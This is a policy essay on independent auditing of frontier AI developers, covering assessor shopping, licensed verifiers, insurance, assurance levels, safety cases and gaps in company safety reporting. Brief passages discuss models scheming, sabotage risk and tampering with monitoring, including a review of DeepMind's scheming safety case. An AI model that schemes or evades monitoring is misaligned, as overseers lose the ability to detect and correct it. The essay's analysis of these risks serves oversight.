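A developer that controls what an assessor examines has less reason to care who the assessor is. In a hypothetical example, a company has ten AI systems, two of which have a serious flaw, and the assessor finds every flaw in the systems it examines. If the assessor picks three systems at random, it has a 53% chance of including at least one flawed system. If the company suspects which two are flawed and offers three of the others, the chance is zero. The assessor's report would be honest and accurate but would not cover the flawed systems.

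If honest assessors would all reach the same conclusion about the same evidence, a developer gains nothing by shopping among them, but it can still get a more favorable result by choosing the scope of the assessment. Clearer standards for judging evidence would therefore do little to prevent developers from choosing a scope that favors them.

Developers keep many versions of their models, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit of the flagship can miss a riskier system among these, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". An audit can also go out of date when the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Both errors can occur without any intent to mislead, because people tend to audit whatever is easiest to examine.

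The terms of OpenAI's pilots limit what the assessors can examine and publish. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run chosen by OpenAI. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for its performance. That is arguably where an outsider would most want to look, so developers don't always choose a scope that favours them. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results, so the public version of its report will leave out a model that may be more capable than any on sale. OpenAI may have good security reasons for this restriction, but it still limits what the public learns.

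### What companies do with the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the broadest study of what happens after an outside evaluation. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to what could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

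The researchers then looked for public responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

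The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a problem. A developer that fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Brundage and colleagues report that developers addressed problems that the UK and US institutes found in tests before release. But the study could include only findings that evaluators had published, and confidential contracts may keep some of the worst ones private.

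If an adverse finding rarely has visible consequences, a developer gains little by avoiding one, which may partly explain why nobody has documented assessor shopping in AI. If so, the record so far is a poor guide to how developers will behave once an audit can expose them to penalties or an IVO can demand changes.

### Licensed verification organisations

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want private assessors to have more authority. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, sets out their case before criticising it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and developers pay for their oversight. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, and the non-profit Fathom turned his version into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers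 work more closely with the technology than any government agency does, and that competition pushes them to improve their methods.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. A licensed IVO would have to report at least every six months, cover models the developer uses only internally, and describe any material limit on its access. The last two duties would make it harder for a developer to control the findings by limiting the scope of the assessment.

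The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give IVOs a good reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to recommend every conceivable fix to protect themselves from blame, which would make the important ones harder to identify.

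Revocation deters lenient reports only if someone is likely to notice them. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer that would leave after a bad report, and the IVO's licence is worth $100 million (these numbers are also invented). If a lenient report carries a 2% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is $2 million, which is less than the $5 million the IVO keeps by being lenient. If regular checks raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss rises to $10 million and the IVO does better by being strict. The chance would stay low if bad assessments came to light only after a disaster.

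A shortage of IVOs would further weaken the threat of revocation. Developers would have to retain an IVO starting one year after the government licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If only one IVO were licensed, developers couldn't shop around, but the government might hesitate to revoke its licence because the whole system would depend on it.

The main objection in the AI Frontiers essay is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. For its separate yearly audit, the FRONTIER bill would forbid payment that depends on the results and bar the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. An auditor that wants next year's contract would still have a reason to please the developer, just as credit rating agencies had a reason to please their clients.

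Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations. Their certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have gone further by shielding developers from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. A full shield would have made certification more valuable to developers and given them more reason to choose a lenient certifier. It would also have removed lawsuits that might have exposed the leniency.

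Trust is a problem for assessors as well as for developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that industry players, policy specialists and businesses were grappling with how to regulate AI in a trustworthy way. Critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with risks from AI. Such ties can bias an assessor towards overstating risks, and a regulator should ask about them. But a developer could also use them as a pretext for replacing a strict assessor.

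### Insurance as an alternative

The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money. An IVO that makes the same mistake may lose only its reputation. Brundage and colleagues agree that insurers have strong reasons to measure risk accurately, and they list payment by insurers among several ways to fund audits.

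Insurers would have trouble pricing the worst risks, however. Frontier AI risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood, and some insurers already exclude harm from AI altogether. The developer would presumably still choose its insurer, and insurers compete on price. An insurer that charges too little to cover a rare disaster can look successful for many years.

A cap on the insurer's payout also weakens the insurer's incentive to pay for audits. As an invented example, suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, while society's is $100 million. A $5 million audit that halved the risk would save society $50 million a year on average but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Insurance gives much better incentives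 for frequent, moderate losses, which insurers can price from experience and pay in full.

### How much an audit can establish

A law that requires an "independent audit", as Illinois's does, can leave open how thorough the audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss |
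|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal documents | Standard tests of this system found no obvious danger | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; test logs, safety cases and interviews with staff | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment |
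| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | No large undisclosed training run took place | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company is complying even if it is trying to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely on evidence they have gathered themselves and check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed. Only the two highest levels aim to rule out deliberate deception, and neither was feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

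"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Transluce's pilot doesn't fit neatly into either level. Transluce has access to safety case documents and test transcripts, which is typical of AAL-2, but the pilot lasts only six weeks and covers a handful of models.

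The levels measure confidence in a conclusion and don't specify how safe a model has to be. An AAL-3 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer had followed a weak framework. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for audits. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their cost estimates and recommendations, but it doesn't make the distinctions between the levels less useful.

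### Safeguards against shopping

If a third party assigns assessors, developers can't choose their own. A regulator could draw a name from a list of qualified bodies, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. With so few AI assessors, the list for a specialised subject such as biology might have only two or three names, and some might have conflicts of interest. Assignment also doesn't determine what is assessed, so the assessor would need the right to choose which systems to examine.

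With pooled fees, developers would pay a levy into a fund, and a regulator or independent body would use it to pay the assessors, so an assessor's next payment wouldn't depend on writing a favourable report. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue could cover a $1 million audit with 0.02% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits, but they find little evidence on how well such funding models work and don't recommend one.

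Without a pool, an AI auditor can't easily avoid depending on single clients. Other professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. An AI auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

Rotating assessors is a weaker safeguard because, although it keeps an assessor and a company from growing too comfortable, the developer can still choose the replacement. Gujarat's old audit system had a rotation rule, and its audits were still unreliable. In AI, rotation would also lose knowledge of a company's systems that takes months to build, and the few qualified assessors would soon have worked for every developer.

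Reviewing the auditors' work may matter most, and the back-checks in Gujarat are an example to follow. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, based on the US board that oversees company accountants. To test for leniency, the new body's staff would have to repeat a sample of each auditor's work on the same AI models.

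## How industry practice becomes the accepted standard

Someone who repeats an auditor's work needs to know what counts as good work. When the law doesn't define this, auditors, regulators and courts often look at what other firms do, so the firms' own habits can become the standard. The sociologist Lauren Edelman traced this process in American employment law.

### Grievance procedures and civil rights law

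The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what counted as compliance. Edelman studied how they did so in a 1992 article, using a national survey of 346 organisations. *Organizations and Law* (2024), a summary of her work by the podcast Talking About Organizations, lists three features of a law that leave organisations to settle what compliance means: ambiguous terms, rules about procedure, and weak enforcement. Many employers responded to the Act with visible measures, such as an equal opportunity office. Other employers tended to copy measures that survived a legal challenge or never faced one.

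In 1999 Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger studied one of these measures, the internal grievance procedure. Employers came to believe that having a procedure would protect them from lawsuits, whether or not it reduced discrimination. Their belief became partly true when some courts started to treat a procedure as evidence of a reasonable effort, though other courts still held employers liable. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and a complaints procedure is a common way to show that.

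In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) looked for the same change more broadly, in a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. The opinions cover only disputes that reached a judge, and they show how judges reasoned but not whether discrimination fell.

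In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book on the subject, Dobbin lists the experts who helped employers develop and justify largely symbolic measures. They include consultants and personnel managers, but also government regulators and the lawyers who sue employers.

A judge who treats a grievance procedure as a good sign may be right at first. In an invented example, 20 of 100 employers discriminate, and 60 of the 80 fair employers have a procedure, compared with 5 of the 20 that discriminate. About 8% of employers with a procedure then discriminate, compared with 43% of those without one. Once courts reward the procedure, every employer adopts it, and 20% of those with a procedure discriminate, the same share as among employers in general. The judge can no longer use the procedure to distinguish fair employers from those that discriminate, even though no employer has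 lied about having one.

### Symbolic compliance, learning and fraud

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms of compliance while changing little about the outcomes they are meant to secure. It differs from fraud, which requires a false statement, such as the pollution readings some auditors in Gujarat made up. An employer with a useless grievance office can still truthfully report that it has one. Symbolic compliance is harder to distinguish from honest learning, in which firms copy a practice because it works.

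| What an outsider could check | Symbolic compliance | Honest learning | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the firm's factual claims are true | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the firm does when evidence shows that the practice fails | Keeps it while courts accept it | Changes or drops it | Hides the evidence |
| Whether the practice ever leads to a decision that costs the firm money | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely, whatever the records show |

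None of these checks is decisive. A firm with nothing wrong will also make few costly decisions, and managers can sincerely believe in a practice that doesn't work. A safety office created for show can also become a real one if the firm hires people who take the job seriously. Zico Kolter testified that the safety committee of OpenAI's board twice formally requested a delay, which is some evidence that the committee is more than symbolic.

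### The Nimrod safety case

British industry has used safety cases as proof of safety for decades, so their record helps show whether an accepted form of evidence works. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case, completed 18 months before the accident, had missed this danger.

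The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the Review's finding that it was "riddled with errors" and that a general assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying had fatally undermined the work. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the ministry had handed the whole job to the aircraft's manufacturers. They left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in the safety case, and very few knew about it.

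Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in other military safety cases. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices, and the documents tended to support the conclusion the customer wanted. Auditors mostly checked the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors checked whether a company followed its safety case but seldom whether the case was adequate. Auditors in Illinois could end up in the same position, because the state's law has them check compliance while developers write their own frameworks.

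Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as one of seven steps that led to the loss, along with poor design, a history of fuel leaks that nobody took seriously, and budget cuts. The safety case did not cause the leak, but the ministry had paid for a search for this kind of hazard, and the finished document gave people a reason to stop looking.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "Risk Cases" because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. (Karnofsky made a similar argument for Anthropic's Risk Reports.) *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases.

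### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, gave confirmation bias as a reason to expect failures like the Nimrod's. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. An unclear standard probably makes this worse, because the people writing the safety case also decide which evidence is relevant.

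Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, replied that British and Australian regulators already deal with confirmation bias by rigorously challenging what companies submit. Leveson had also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support the claim. The data he pointed to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they can't show what the rules changed.

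Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 review of the British rules by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, sometimes because a company had never examined its operations so systematically before. The review collected perceived benefits and drawbacks, so it shows that many people found safety cases useful, but not that safety cases reduced deaths.

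No rigorous study seems to have established whether safety cases reduce accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for their value as poor and note the lack of controlled studies. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, so they had a strong reason to report better evidence if it existed. They also call the worry about confirmation bias credible. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed technical rules, because money spent on writing safety cases is probably taken from other safety work.

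Major accidents are so rare that even a large benefit from safety cases would be hard to see. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. Over 20 years, we would expect one accident instead of two. But even with no improvement, the industry would have about a 41% chance of one accident or none in that time.

British safety-critical industries treat safety cases as "accepted best practice", according to The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, which also warns that they can become a paper exercise. The practice may well deserve its reputation, but it gained that reputation without anyone measuring its effect on accidents. Grievance procedures similarly gained legal weight without proof that they reduced discrimination.

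### From company policy to law

Edelman describes employers working out what a vague law required after it was passed, whereas AI companies wrote their safety frameworks before there was a law. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 the leading companies promised governments that they would keep and follow them. California, New York and the EU then based their rules on the same documents. According to Gallagher, they did so because the companies understood their systems best and because legislators could not have passed anything that ignored the industry's existing approach.

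The state laws have all three features that Edelman identified: they leave acceptable risk largely undefined, they mostly require developers to write, publish and follow procedures, and their fines are small. The last step of her process has not happened, because no court or regulator has publicly ruled that a company's framework is good enough. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to that step, since a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act.

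Experts have already begun to settle what some of the terms mean. Feakins and colleagues report that two prominent international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, take their definition of a safety case from two papers about AI, one of them by Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues think this work departs from established practice. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe rests partly on tests, but also on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its development. Safety cases for AI tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release because the developer's tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticised.

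They come from the older field, so they have a professional interest in its methods. Developers also can't design a model's behaviour the way engineers design an engine, so they have to rely more on tests. But testing at the end of development takes less work than recording safety decisions from the beginning, and if reviewers start calling the tests a safety case, developers will have little reason to produce the record.

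The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would partly write industry practice into federal law. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers' frameworks would have to incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry approaches. They would also have to meet minimum requirements, which a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set after public comment.

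With so few developers, the meaning of "widely accepted" is unclear. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine included capability thresholds and seven included a commitment on elicitation. An auditor might count both as widely accepted, or only the first. If two companies dropped their commitments on elicitation, only a minority of the frameworks would include one, and the legal standard might weaken even though nobody had learned anything new about elicitation.

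In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or included a plan to estimate it. The three are harsh critics who expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but anyone can check this finding against the frameworks. A regulator who looked only at common practice would therefore find no risk limit to copy. The bill's minimum requirements could set one, but the companies would be the best-informed participants in the public comment period and would have the most to lose from a strict limit.

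### Anthropic's two documents

When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic complied through its Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) voluntary. Less than two months later, it dropped the RSP's commitment to pause. If the RSP had been its legal framework, the company would have been changing a binding document. Gallagher and the Midas Project see the use of separate documents as an attempt to minimise legal duties, which they consider worse because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with the shorter framework because the company designed it to be easy to pass, though this claim about motive is an inference.

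A company that intended to keep its promises could have made the same choice. Suppose a framework contains 50 specific commitments and each has a 5% chance of slipping each year, perhaps because a test runs late. The company should expect two or three violations a year, compared with one every two years if it had made only ten commitments. SB 53 penalises broken promises but doesn't reward detailed ones, so a careful lawyer would recommend fewer commitments even to an honest client. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep revising a policy it regarded as experimental.

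One way to test these explanations is to watch whether Anthropic adds commitments to its binding compliance framework once they have proved practical. Anthropic has applied the ASL-3 safeguards against biological weapons since May 2025 and has promised to maintain or improve them. If it keeps its legal duties narrow only because it is unsure what it can deliver, it could add this promise at little risk. Leaving out even the promises it already keeps would make Gallagher's explanation more likely.

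Other companies will notice which framework regulators accept. If the shorter framework satisfies California, a competitor with a longer one carries legal risk for no legal benefit, and its lawyers will probably suggest shortening it.

### How cheap evidence becomes the expected evidence

Auditors in Illinois will start work in 2028 with no earlier reports to guide them, so they will probably ask what other developers submit. If most submit benchmark scores, an auditor will find it hard to fault a developer for doing the same. Each report that accepts benchmark scores will then make it easier for the next one to accept them.

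Common practice therefore affects whether a developer runs an uplift trial. In the earlier example with a $1 billion launch, assessors accepted benchmarks 60% of the time and a trial 90% of the time, and the developer preferred the trial unless the delay cut the launch's value by about a third. If common practice raises the acceptance rate for benchmarks to 85%, a delay that cuts the launch's value by only 6% is enough to make the developer skip the trial, even though neither test has become better or worse at detecting dangerous models.

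Developers can also come to rely on old results. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson first replied that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. Reusing results is sensible when an update changes little, but if auditors get used to accepting it, developers will have less reason to check how much has changed.

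Fixed templates would tell developers more clearly what to submit, but they would also make these habits harder to change by preserving whatever evidence was common when the templates were written. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system it describes.

The same process can raise standards. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 without proof that their models needed them, and a developer that released a similar model without such safeguards would now have to explain why. If several leading companies published uplift trials, auditors might begin to expect those too. A rich developer might welcome that, since smaller competitors would find the trials harder to afford. But the first company to publish one risks having auditors ask for another with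 every later model. That gives it a reason to describe the trial as research and keep it out of the system card.

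## What frontier developers have published as safety evidence

If unclear standards push developers towards evidence that is easy to produce, we would expect their reports to contain many benchmark scores and few uplift trials, and most new tests to measure much the same things as the old ones. We would also expect the reports to leave out details that would help an outsider reject a conclusion, such as which results would have led the company to a different one.

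Developers would give evidence against this prediction if they ran expensive tests that nobody required, published results that hurt them, or held back a model because of those results. A shortage of trials is weak evidence either way, because even a company that badly wanted the answer would struggle to finish a long trial before its next model was ready. Omissions that are easy to fix are stronger evidence. A company can copy experts' benchmark scores from a published paper in minutes, so neither money nor delay explains leaving them out.

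### What the systematic studies found

A company could use its safety framework to commit in advance to the evidence it will require. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

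A company that matched the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall. The gap between this best-case score and the median is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, at 75% against 20%. For risk analysis, the best-case score is only 39%. Risk analysis could be weak because nobody yet seems to know how to do it well, but immature science can't explain why seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

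These scores cover written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

Companies' descriptions of their own practice have similar gaps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that took part in a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described matched real-world outcomes. Companies with less to show may not have volunteered, so the wider industry could look worse.

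Counts of each kind of evidence are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks were the most common type of biological risk evaluation in companies' model cards. *Evaluation Cards* describes a tool that gathers 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks for 5,816 models, about 18 per model, and finds systematic gaps in how developers report results. Neither source shows that benchmarks have displaced trials, since companies might have run just as few trials if benchmarks didn't exist.

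The largest comparison of evaluations by developers and outsiders covers bias, privacy, environmental impact and other social effects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for an evaluation described in enough detail to interpret. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because the researchers found outside papers by searching for each topic, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out.

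The average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models released three years later. Reporting also declined within individual companies. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. These companies had reported such results before, so a lack of suitable methods can't be the whole explanation.

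Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said companies often run evaluations only if doing so helps the business or "if regulation forces us". Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, and they may be weaker for catastrophic risks, where a mistake could also harm the company.

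The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, which includes capability tests, uplift trials and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Meta received a D+, xAI received a D-, and the other four companies each received an F. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

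These studies are less independent of each other than they look. SaferAI's staff scored the frameworks, and one staff member also helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria for part of its index.

### Biology tests in company reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the biology and chemistry benchmarks in three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to judge a test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the wider range of tests in some of the same reports.

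| Model | Biology and chemistry tests | Experts' scores for comparison | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At least ten kinds, including an uplift trial and expert red-teaming | For some tests | Deloitte did red-teaming, and several outside organisations supplied tests |
| OpenAI's o3 | Four benchmarks | For some tests | Outside organisations supplied or helped to develop the benchmarks |
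| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six scores from public benchmarks, and open-ended assessments by experts | None for the benchmarks | Outside organisations created the benchmarks |

Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues summarise, 16 were each fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No company gave an example question from its benchmarks, fully described how it had elicited the model's abilities, or specified what results would prove its conclusion wrong. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether any score would have led the company to a different decision.

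Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' published scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Google's omission made the results look less alarming and would have been easy to fix. (On one of the tests, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

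Google gave margins of error for a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic left them out. Such differences suggest that each company was deciding for itself what a report should contain. If the companies had all been hiding the same awkward facts, they would probably have left out the same details. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most regulations and company frameworks offer no guidance on rigorous reporting. That lack of guidance would produce these differences even if no company intended to conceal anything.

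A reasonable choice of test format can also hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which models had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Only after OpenAI's report came out did SecureBio publish its recommendation to use the harder version.

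xAI's evidence was thinner. The late 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's table lists four benchmarks on biology and chemistry, with no classification of the model under the company's safety framework. In 2026, the experts who graded xAI for the institute still found large gaps in its tests and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release.

The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI contain more demanding evidence. Anthropic ran a virology uplift trial for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card, gives average scores from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the most capable set-up. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate biology tests for the High and Critical levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both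 GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, High for biological and chemical capabilities.

Outsiders still can't reproduce many of the results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some headline scores depended on Anthropic's internal tools or large computing budgets. But it found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with others and whether test material had leaked into their training data.

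About three of the roughly fifty pages on alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover work by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Page counts are a crude measure, since a short outside assessment can matter more than a long internal one, but these counts are consistent with the finding in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* that developers ran most published evaluations themselves.

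### Tests of automated AI research

Companies rely even more on their own judgement when assessing whether a model could automate AI research. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and progressing at the expected rate. METR reached the same conclusion from outside tests. Anthropic's judgement depends on how it compares the model with its staff, whom few outsiders have seen at work.

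It also affects later judgements. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was below the threshold because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This comparison takes little work and is sensible if Mythos 5 really is below the threshold. If Anthropic was wrong about that, the comparison can't show that Sonnet 5 is below the threshold, however many tests it includes.

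OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. A company trying to avoid extra duties could have used the uncertainty to rate both models below High, although the High rating did not prevent Astra's release. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no data from xAI on automated AI research.

### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, and the new version scored much higher on abstract reasoning. This raised the question of how long old evidence remains valid. Google at first relied on its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, arguing that Deep Think ran on that model, and mentioned additional safety tests only when the Midas Project asked again.

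Gallagher reports that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card, a week after the update. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. But the inference rests mainly on the timing and the size of the improvement, and Google's spokesperson had said otherwise.

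Google may have kept its promise in either case. The passage Gallagher quotes from its framework commits the company to new evaluations after "a material increase in performance" but doesn't mention publishing them. A higher score on abstract puzzles doesn't mean that a model has become better at making weapons, but it is a good reason to check. Google could easily have rerun its biology benchmarks and published the scores. Because it didn't publish the additional tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were thorough.

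### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind disclosed much more about a different risk in its safety case on scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. The safety case argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. It says a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. Tests on stand-in tasks suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

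*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) appeared in April, ten months after Google's report on the model. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research.

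The safety case doesn't define "severe harm". In an earlier paper, Google DeepMind wrote that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that they couldn't assess a safety claim without knowing what it covered, so they defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets its financial limit at hundreds of billions of dollars. A model capable of causing $10 billion in damage would fail under the reviewers' definition but could pass under OpenAI's.

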